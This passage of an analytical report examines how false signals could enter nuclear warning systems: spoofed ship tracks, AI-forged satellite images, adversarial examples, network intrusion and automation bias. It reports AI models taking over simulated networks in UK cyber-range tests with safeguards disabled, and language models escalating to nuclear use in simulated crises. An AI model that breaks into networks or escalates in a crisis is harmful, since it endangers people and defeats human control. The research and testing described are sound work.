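| Ship-tracking broadcasts | The message format and whether the track is plausible | Whether the ship is there | Radar, a satellite picture, a harbour camera | One skilled person |
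| Satellite pictures | The supplier, the date and the match with older pictures | Whether a copy found online is unaltered | A new picture from another supplier | One person for a fake on social media, probably a state for a supplier's archive |
| Radar | Whether the echo fits the pulse and moves like a real object | Whether a solid object made the echo | A radar elsewhere, a heat sensor | Armed forces |
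| Missile-warning satellites | The brightness and movement of a heat source | What is producing the heat | Radar | A state, if anyone |
| Data networks | Whether the sender has the right key | Whether the data were true when they went in | A separate line from the sensor | Almost anyone for a careless company, probably a state for a nuclear command |

The last column is a judgement based mainly on how each feed works, since so few cases are public.

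### How a ship's position goes wrong

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). A good receiver will detect a position jump of 50 kilometres in a second, but a consistent set of false signals can go undetected. Armed forces have encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, though an enemy can still jam them.

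Most large ships also broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. The position usually comes from satellite navigation, so an error in one ship's position also appears on the charts of nearby ships. "It's just chaos on your electronic chart display," the engineer Todd Humphreys said in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

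A track can also show a ship that doesn't exist. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes yachts that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, supposedly detected by coastal antennas with a range of about 60 miles. The yachts came from a website that ran simulated sailing races. Someone had fed their positions into a public AIS site, which passed them on to other data services. Real ships nearby would not have received the false positions, because nobody broadcast them by radio.

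### Warships that were somewhere else

In February 2021 nine Swedish naval vessels appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres in the Baltic, and the Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at Global Fishing Watch and the environmental group SkyTruth, found a pattern in the false messages that genuine ones lacked. He then searched a worldwide database and found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 warships, almost all American or European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

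Bergman compared the tracks of 15 of these ships, from seven countries, with satellite pictures taken at the same moment. None of the pictures showed the ship where the suspect track had put it. When the same ships were sending normal AIS messages, the pictures showed them in the right place, so the satellites were able to detect them. On 18 September 2020, for example, a radar satellite picked up two fishing boats of about 30 metres in the North Sea but no trace of the USNS Bruce C. Heezen, a 100-metre American survey ship that was supposedly nearby. The remaining tracks, more than 80, are suspected fakes.

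Some of the tracks, if real, would have been serious incidents. One placed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters near Kaliningrad. No satellite picture was available for that track, but Bergman doubted it, partly because a real intrusion would have caused an outcry. In all, 11 warships from NATO and allied countries seemed to enter Russian waters or the disputed waters around Crimea, and two Russian warships seemed to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. Nobody has established who made the tracks.

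The episode closest to a military confrontation involved the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS data showed both ships leaving Odessa for Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. According to USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified*, they were still in Odessa, 180 miles away, where a live webcam showed them at the dock. Four days later, Defender sailed through waters that Russia claims around Crimea. Russia said its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path.

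There is no evidence that the false track affected the Russian response. Russian warships had been following the group in the Black Sea, so Moscow had little need for a public website to find it. Anders Puck Nielsen, a Danish naval analyst quoted by Euronews (2021), suspected that the false track was meant to signal to the crews that someone knew what they were doing.

None of these tracks is known to have changed what a navy did. Britain's defence ministry said false positions for the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and its escorts had no "operational impact", according to *Carrier Strike Group Led by HMS Queen Elizabeth* (2021). Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war (*Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* (2021)). A commander looking for an enemy destroyer would use radar, aircraft and submarines.

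The false tracks are better suited to persuading outsiders. Bergman worried that someone could use one to justify an attack. He also thought that Defender's own AIS broadcast helped during the real passage, because without it a forger could easily have faked a track closer to shore. Such a track would cause harm afterwards, when each government was trying to show that the other had started the confrontation.

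### The Gulf, 2025 and 2026

Navigation interference around the Iran wars was larger in scale and mostly had a different purpose. During the war of June 2025 it affected about 1,600 vessels, and at its peak nearly a quarter of vessels in the region had trouble at least once in a day, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025). Soon after the new war began on 28 February 2026, Windward, a maritime intelligence company, counted more than 1,100 affected ships in 24 hours. False positions placed some of them at airports and one group inside a nuclear power plant. By 7 March Windward was counting more than 1,650 affected ships.

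Some false ship data is easy to spot. Defense Mirror's *Ship Clusters Appear near Strait of Hormuz* mentions a tanker that reported a speed of 102 knots, when such ships usually manage about 16. A few days later the false data became more plausible. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported that ships off the Emirati coast appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait when they were not.

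Much of this was probably a side effect of air defence. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* suggests that both sides were responsible, and that Gulf states may have been interfering with signals on their own shores to divert Iranian drones. An analyst quoted by Lloyd's List thought that Iran was trying to stop others from using the strait and that its neighbours had switched on their drone defences.

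Traffic through the strait fell from 120 crossings on 26 February to five on 4 March, mainly because of missiles and drones rather than the interference, according to Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026). Some tankers turned back or switched off their AIS, but the records don't show whether their crews feared missiles or distrusted the positions on their charts. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipping association BIMCO, describes the clearest attempt to manipulate ships, in which attackers placed false AIS echoes near their routes to make them change course or speed. It advised crews to prioritise what they could see by eye or on radar.

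No published account describes a navy or air force using force because of a false position. If the drone defences worked, though, they changed where weapons went, which creates a separate risk. A diverted drone can hit something its owner never aimed at, perhaps in a neutral country, and the victims will have trouble believing it was an accident. This is a possibility rather than a documented case from the Gulf, but it could happen without a forger or a deceived commander.

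A ship's radar also depends partly on satellite navigation. According to the Radionavigation Lab, GPS synchronises clocks on board and helps regulate radar equipment. If the chart goes wrong and the captain turns to the radar, the same fault may have affected it too.

### Forged satellite pictures

In early March 2026 the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite pictures of what it called "completely destroyed" American radar equipment in Qatar. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that researchers traced the second picture to a year-old Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain that had been altered with AI.

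Fact-checkers found several signs that the image was fake. DW found that the "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025 down to the positions of the vehicles, while buildings changed shape in the "after" picture. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark that the company's AI tools leave in their images. A careful forger would avoid leaving a watermark, but would find it harder to avoid a match with older pictures, because making a real base look right requires copying it.

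Iran had attacked the base shown in the fake image. DW notes that genuine images from two satellite companies, Planet Labs and Airbus, showed damage there. An analyst who exposed the fake and concluded that the base was intact would have been wrong.

A picture like this could mislead the attackers, who cannot inspect the site to see whether their strike succeeded, but not American commanders, who could check their own radar. An Iranian officer who believed it might have skipped a second strike, or might have expected American defences to be weaker than they were. A government with its own satellites could take another picture, but one that buys images depends on what companies will sell. The Decoder reports that limits on imagery during the war left gaps in which fakes spread more easily.

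Inserting a forged image into an imagery company's archive would be much more serious than posting one on X, because buyers would receive it from a source they trust. Inserting it would take a break-in or a corrupt employee. The best defence would be to buy the same view from a second company.

#### How well do detectors and analysts do?

Detectors for fake faces are little help with satellite images because, as *Deepfake Geography* (2025) explains, they often look for odd blinking or skin texture, which landscapes don't have. The study used about 134,000 real and AI-made satellite images to train two kinds of detector. Convolutional networks, which examine small patches, were good at finding local oddities, while vision transformers, which compare distant parts of an image, were better at detecting terrain that changed in unnatural ways.

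Detectors of forged images can score well when the test is easy. *TerraDiT* (2026) trained a very simple detector on pictures from SDXL, a general-purpose image generator, and got detection scores between about 93 and 99 on four sets of images (lower scores would mean more convincing fakes). But the detector was tested on fakes from the same generator it had trained on, and in a crisis nobody would know which tool the forger had used.

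Results on pictures collected from the internet are much worse. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) cites F1 scores of 0.41 to 0.77 for leading open-source detectors. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged images that really are fake, with recall R, the share of fakes that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. One that scores 0.77 might miss almost a quarter of the fakes, and almost a quarter of its alarms might be false. In the same study, US government intelligence analysts became better at telling real images from AI-made ones after 30 minutes of training. That is encouraging for such short training, but the test used ordinary photorealistic images, and satellite images could be harder or easier to judge.

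Even a good detector would raise many false alarms when checking a large volume of images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 90 per cent of fakes, wrongly flags 5 per cent of real pictures, and one picture in 1,000 is fake. Among 1,000 pictures it would flag about 50 real ones and, most of the time, the fake, so an analyst would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

The forgery that matters most to a military analyst may be small, such as two missile launchers added to an otherwise genuine picture. Researchers have only recently begun building test datasets for finding the altered part of a satellite image, including *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) and *GDD* (2026).

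### Changes that fool only the machine

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) misclassify it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. In a 2014 demonstration, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The classifier had labelled the original a panda with 58 per cent confidence, but it labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence.

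A simple classifier shows why this works. Suppose that it multiplies the brightness of each pixel, x, by a weight, w, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A high score means "missile launcher". An attacker who may change each pixel by only a tiny amount ε can darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten those with negative ones. Every change then pushes the score down, by a total of

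ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With a million pixels, the total change in the score is a million times ε times the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size would move the score only about a thousandth as far, because they would mostly cancel out. So a classifier can remain accurate under ordinary noise and still fail badly against a chosen pattern. Modern networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often respond to small changes in much the same way.

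An attacker usually cannot edit the images inside an enemy's satellite, but might alter the object being photographed. In 2017 researchers at MIT 3D-printed a toy turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. In principle, a pattern on a lorry's roof could make a classifier miss a missile launcher or label an ordinary lorry as one. The attacker would need to know a lot about the classifier or have a similar one to test against, and the pattern would have to work despite haze, shadow and an unknown camera angle. The attacker would therefore probably be a state with a serious intelligence service. Inflatable decoys are cheaper and can fool people as well as classifiers.

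The obvious second check is a person who looks at the picture, since the pattern that fools the program will seldom fool them. This works for a false launcher, because the program's alert draws someone's attention to it. It fails for a hidden one, because nobody looks closely at the thousands of pictures in which the program found nothing. (Classifiers also make mistakes without an attacker's help, which is probably the more common problem.)

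### Radar and missile warning

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. An object's distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so a device that picks up the pulse and sends back a delayed copy can make the radar show an object that is not there. Armed forces have long used this technique to confuse the radars that guide weapons.

Deceiving a missile-warning radar is much harder. The false missile would have to appear far away and high up, then follow a believable path for several minutes, with consistent distance, speed and direction. A second radar elsewhere would have a different angle and probably expose the deception. The simplest way to produce a convincing rocket on radar is to launch one, as scientists did from Norway in 1995 with no intent to deceive. Few groups other than states can do that, and the launch site would reveal who they were.

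To deceive a warning satellite, a forger would need a heat source that was bright enough, in a plausible place and moving like a missile. Sunlight on clouds passed for a missile in 1983, but only in a rare alignment. A group that can fill a shipping map with fake destroyers is still far from being able to deceive a warning satellite.

An attacker might not have to imitate a launch to add to the evidence for a missile strike. Blinding a sensor is easier than deceiving it, and under the crisis rule that Barrett and colleagues cite, losing the sensor can itself count as a sign of attack.

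### Entering the network

The data are also vulnerable after they leave the sensor. Encryption and digital signatures let a command post check that a message came from the right sender and that nobody altered it on the way. They don't protect against data that were already false when the sender's computer signed them. In June 1980 the lines transmitted the failing chip's false counts unchanged, and officers caught the error by comparing the counts with data straight from the sensors. To escape that check, an intruder would have to corrupt both routes, or the one program that combines them.

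AI has quickly become much better at breaking into computer networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network of a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, AISI reported.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a far harder test, which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The simulated company has strong protections, and the test's builders left no deliberate way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every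 time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

These results do not show that an AI could enter a nuclear command's network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and that no security team was watching or responding, although automatic protection was running. The models also started with a connection to the network, and a configuration mistake gave them a better position than AISI had intended. Nuclear commands try to keep their most important systems away from outside connections, so an attacker would first have to find a way to connect.

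The models also had a different goal, which was to obtain an administrator's credentials on ordinary Windows systems. Someone who wanted to fake a missile attack would need to control specialised equipment, understand its data in detail and keep the displays at several command posts consistent with each other. The tests provide no evidence about any of that. But they make it unwise to assume that a network is safe just because an intrusion would take too many hours of expert work. AISI thought the models could do better with a larger budget or human guidance.

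Small groups may soon get similar tools. AISI found in 2025 that open models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber skills. Later tests found a smaller gap, although AISI cautioned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the jump of spring 2026. Criminals are already using the AI tools available to them. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses.

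Such groups also have easier targets than the warning network, including the people who run it. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. They describe how an adversary could use commercial data to identify nuclear personnel, then deceive or threaten them through private email, calls and social media, which their employers do not monitor. They also argue that keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions may not be enough if technology corrupts the information the human sees.

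An intruder could undermine trust in a military system without altering any data. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* warns that a cyberattack on command and control could erode a country's confidence in its deterrent. Suppose engineers find foreign software in a warning network during a crisis. It may be there to spy or to blind the network before an attack, and the code could look much the same in either case. The engineers might need days to find out what it does and whether there is more of it, and until then commanders could not fully trust a display that showed no missiles.

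## Errors made by AI inside warning and intelligence systems

A warning system can go wrong because the software that interprets its data makes mistakes, even if nobody has forged the data or broken into the system. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Newer versions use machine learning, in which a program learns its own rules from examples. They can find patterns that engineers would miss, but often nobody can explain exactly why they reached a particular answer.

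### What is in use and what is planned

American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while people interpret the results, as Agahi describes. AI is also used in some other parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists. Scharre and Depp mention work on one such use, protecting NC3 networks from hackers, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

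Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command would bring opportunities and risks. Two years later they wrote that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But ordinary intelligence also affects how leaders interpret a nuclear crisis, and AI adoption is much further along there. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps American forces identify targets. In the Iran war, it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. The false report about the Chinese ship also came from ordinary intelligence work.

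Other American systems are still being planned or developed. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Pentagon was still planning its software for combining satellite, radar and intelligence data. The U.S. Space Force says missile tracking and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence", and it wants to demonstrate an interceptor system by 2028. AI that advises a president during an attack is more speculative. Specialists at the February meeting discussed it as a possible use and thought it could be extremely risky.

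Perimeter, Russia's best-known automated system, dates from the Cold War and followed fixed rules, and it may still be in service in some form. China's missile-warning network is much newer, and Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping to build it. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but software that only analyses warning data would not break that promise. None of this shows how much AI Russian or Chinese warning crews use, and because both countries are secretive, a lack of public evidence doesn't mean they use little.

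### One false alert from sensor to briefing

Suppose a gas pipeline explodes near an enemy missile base during a crisis, and a fireball rises for about a minute. A warning system like the one the Pentagon is planning detects it. The numbers in this example are invented.

Information is first lost when software filters the raw data. The satellite produces more readings than anyone could look at, so the software keeps only the brightest. It keeps the fireball but drops a fainter line of burning gas along the ground, which would have shown an analyst what had happened. No one who handles the data later knows that the dropped readings existed.

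Next, a classifier compares the fireball with the three kinds of event its makers trained it on: missile launches, wildfires and reflected sunlight. It gives each a score, z, and a standard formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

If the scores are 4 for a missile, 1 for a wildfire and 0 for sunlight, the missile's share is 94 per cent. The classifier has no category for an exploding pipeline, so the correct answer gets no share. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of −4, −7 and −8 would also give the missile 94 per cent. Yet such low scores could mean that the event is unlike anything in the program's training data.

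An AI warning system's score of "missile, 94%" depends on how common missiles were in its training examples, but an officer who sees it will probably take it as the chance that a missile is in the air. If half of the training examples were missiles, a score of 94 per cent multiplies the odds of a missile by 94/6, or about 16. If only one in 1,000 of the heat sources that the satellite flags in practice is a missile, the chance is then about 1.5 per cent by Bayes' rule.

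The system then combines this result with two other reports. One correctly states that the missile base went on alert that morning, and the system multiplies the odds by 3. The other is a phone video of a bright light rising over the base, captioned as a launch. The system multiplies the odds by another 10 for the video, which should add almost nothing because it shows the same fireball.

| How the program combines the reports | Chance of a missile |
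|---|---|
| Starts from 1.5% and ignores the video as a duplicate | about 4.5% |
| Starts from 1.5% and counts the video as separate evidence | about 32% |
| Starts from 94% and counts the video as separate evidence | about 99.8% |

A language model now condenses the result into a sentence: "Probable missile launch, corroborated by open-source video." The word "corroborated" repeats the double counting but leaves out the numbers needed to check it. "Probable" could mean 60 per cent or 99 per cent. The summary also leaves out that no radar has reported anything yet.

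The officer has about a minute to brief the president. He says a satellite has detected a launch and a second source has confirmed it. Each person and program has passed on roughly what they received, but the officer is now reporting a launch as fact when the evidence made it about 4.5 per cent likely.

Radar would expose the mistake after several minutes, when no missile rose above the horizon, but Barrett and colleagues assume that in a crisis one type of sensor may be enough. It could also help to give the classifier a category for unfamiliar events, and to list in the summary which reports share a source and which sensors have detected nothing. These additions would make the briefing longer, which is a real drawback when the president has fifteen minutes.

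Errors can also enter before any AI handles the data. The strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents it as a warning about relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. Software that speeds up targeting does not by itself correct mistakes in its source data, and it leaves people less time to notice them.

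### Why nobody knows the error rate in a crisis

Messmer's point about the shortage of crisis data applies to testing as well as training. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists the lack of data on nuclear war among the reasons automated nuclear systems could fail. This lack of data also prevents engineers from measuring how often the systems would fail.

The shortage of data limits how low an error rate testing can establish. If a system makes an error with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So a system that has detected 300 test launches without a miss might still miss up to about 1 per cent of them. This limit applies only to launches that resemble the tests, which usually involve one missile from a known site on an announced date.

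The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a system raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 crisis days, engineers would need about 3,000 crisis days without one. Under Barrett and colleagues' inputs, the United States and Russia spend an average of fourteen hours a year in crisis, so collecting those days would take about 5,000 years.

Simulated attacks can fill some of the gap, but they test the software only against attacks its designers imagined. Recent wars have also provided data from real launches. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, for example, and data from those launches should help engineers train software to recognise a missile amid the clutter of a war. The data would not help the software much to distinguish a limited conventional strike from the start of a nuclear attack.

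The peacetime rate is probably too low for a crisis as well. In a crisis, more launchers move, more radars are jammed and more fires burn, so the software processes more events that it could misread.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting described AI models as "spiky", meaning they are very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. A model's success at sorting satellite images is therefore weak evidence of how well it would judge a possible launch. The meeting's report recommends testing each nuclear use of AI separately, including for false alarms and deliberate deception, and testing the people and software together.

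### Do people trust the machine too much?

A crew that doubts the software can catch many of its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would weaken that protection. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults for this bias, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

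Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. It also randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much participants knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that it was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with some, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

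These rates include every change of answer, even corrections, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more bias. The participants also did little better than chance in five practice rounds with no time limit, averaging 2.65 right answers when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a well-tested adviser. A more useful result counts only the changes that turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among participants who did badly in practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose with their knowledge of AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

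#### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds with AI advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When it was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, according to a statistical model.

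The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the civilian rates were almost the same in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, though the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used a chatbot in that time.

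#### Ignoring a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice.

That figure is probably much too high, because the count seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was already right and kept that answer did not reject any advice. Each person had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about four out of nine. Counting every easier round with advice would give roughly 520 for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, close to the 516 and 1,592 in the analysis.

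Military crews have shot down aircraft by mistake both after rejecting a correct automated identification and after relying on a faulty one. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of errors in the automated identification system and a habit of relying on the automatic settings.

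Telling crews to be more suspicious of the software would make them less likely to accept its errors but more likely to reject its correct warnings. They need to know when the software tends to fail, which is harder to learn as the software improves. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A warning crew might work with an excellent classifier for years before its first serious false alarm.

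The conditions in these experiments differ greatly from those in a missile-warning centre. The participants worked alone, no lives were at stake, and they could not make the other common error, which is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The results suggest that training could reduce automation bias, but they do not provide an error rate that could be used in a model of nuclear war.

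### The case for AI in warning

The fair comparison for AI is with existing systems and tired crews, which also make mistakes. The software that Northrop Grumman was developing could remove many false tracks before they reached an officer. Agahi also describes how a program could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and flag readings that suggest a broken sensor.

Such software might have helped in some of the well-known false alarms. In June 1980, even a simple program could have detected that the missile counts matched no sensor data. In 1995, a program that predicted the Norwegian rocket's path, or matched the launch to Norway's advance notice, might have saved Russian crews several minutes. The November 1979 alarm would have been harder for a classifier because the test data imitated an attack, but a program that compared the display with the sensors could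 still have detected the error.

Faster checking of alarms could matter most when leaders have little time to decide. In Barrett and colleagues' model, about 40 per cent of false alarms that suggest a submarine attack on the United States are still unexplained when that time runs out. If AI halved the average time crews need to explain an alarm, the figure would fall to about 18 per cent. Faster checking would hardly help Russian leaders, who would have practically no time to decide in such an attack.

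Reducing false alarms also makes the remaining ones more convincing. In the earlier invented example, a sensor with one false alarm per 1,000 days gave a 50 per cent chance of attack after an alert on a crisis day. If AI cut its false alarms to one per 10,000 days, that chance would rise to about 91 per cent. The change is worthwhile if the improvement is real, because it removes nine out of ten false alarms. But if the improvement holds only in peacetime, leaders in a crisis will think an attack is 91 per cent likely when the right figure is still 50 per cent.

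The risk of error is a reason to start with uses that people can check. A crew can inspect a sensor that an AI flags as probably broken, but would have to take its estimate of a 91 per cent chance of attack on trust. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using AI for maintenance, searching for security flaws, spotting anomalies and sorting images. It also wants new tests and fresh authorisation before anyone moves such a tool closer to launch decisions.

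Whether the time AI saves makes a crisis safer depends on how people use it. A speaker at the February meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk. If AI finishes its analysis five minutes sooner, a crew can spend those minutes checking the result, or a leader can order a strike five minutes earlier. To ensure that crews use the time for checking, procedures would have to reserve it, and a military that values speed may be reluctant to do that.

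### Automatic retaliation

A system that retaliates automatically removes the last person who could stop an error. The Soviet Union came close to building one with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter was meant to guarantee a counterstrike even if an American attack had killed the Soviet leadership.

Once someone had switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still had to decide. A false satellite alarm could not have set off this process, because the system responded only to an actual explosion.

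Some American strategists want a system like Perimeter. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that new weapons leave so little time to respond that an enemy might hope to destroy the American command before it could retaliate. If retaliation were certain, the enemy would have no reason to try. Such a system might also make false alarms less dangerous, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait before responding.

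That argument fails for a system that fires on a warning. A machine programmed to launch on any warning serious enough to convene an American Threat Assessment Conference would have fired on six false signals between 1977 and 1983. Its designers would surely require stronger evidence, but they would have to set the threshold without knowing the error rate in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Unlike those losses, which the market recovered, the deaths from a nuclear strike would be permanent.

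#### Are automated threats more believable?

A government might accept the danger of letting a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons because it makes a threat more convincing. Carrying out a nuclear threat against another nuclear power would usually be suicidal, so the other side may assume it is a bluff. A computer would carry out the threat regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account. A leader who hands over the decision gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

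Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three British survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support military action anyway.

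| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO acts | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for military action | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | Not statistically significant |

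In the first experiment, 20 per cent strongly opposed military action against the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent when Putin kept control. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported action in each version. The second experiment used milder wording, which left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

The politicians' answers do not fit the theory well. They became more willing to back down even though they did not think the automated threat was more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less certain of their estimates, or thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was automated. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, and 117 people is a small sample. In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz describe the automated threats as more credible, but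 only the public rated them that way.

Participants in the scenario also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would find this hard to prove without revealing enough for an enemy to hack or disable the system. It would also have to decide whether to keep an off switch. An off switch would let its officers stop a false alarm, but the enemy could expect them to stop a real launch too, and the threat would lose much of its force.

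## Language models as leaders and advisers in simulated crises

A language model is much less predictable than a system with fixed rules, such as Perimeter, so researchers have to test how it responds as a national leader or adviser in a simulated crisis. To understand the risk from false signals, they need to know whether a model limits the error, by doubting the signal or waiting, or makes it worse by retaliating.

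This research began in 2024, when Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed.

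### A tournament with built-in accidents

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, a tournament in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

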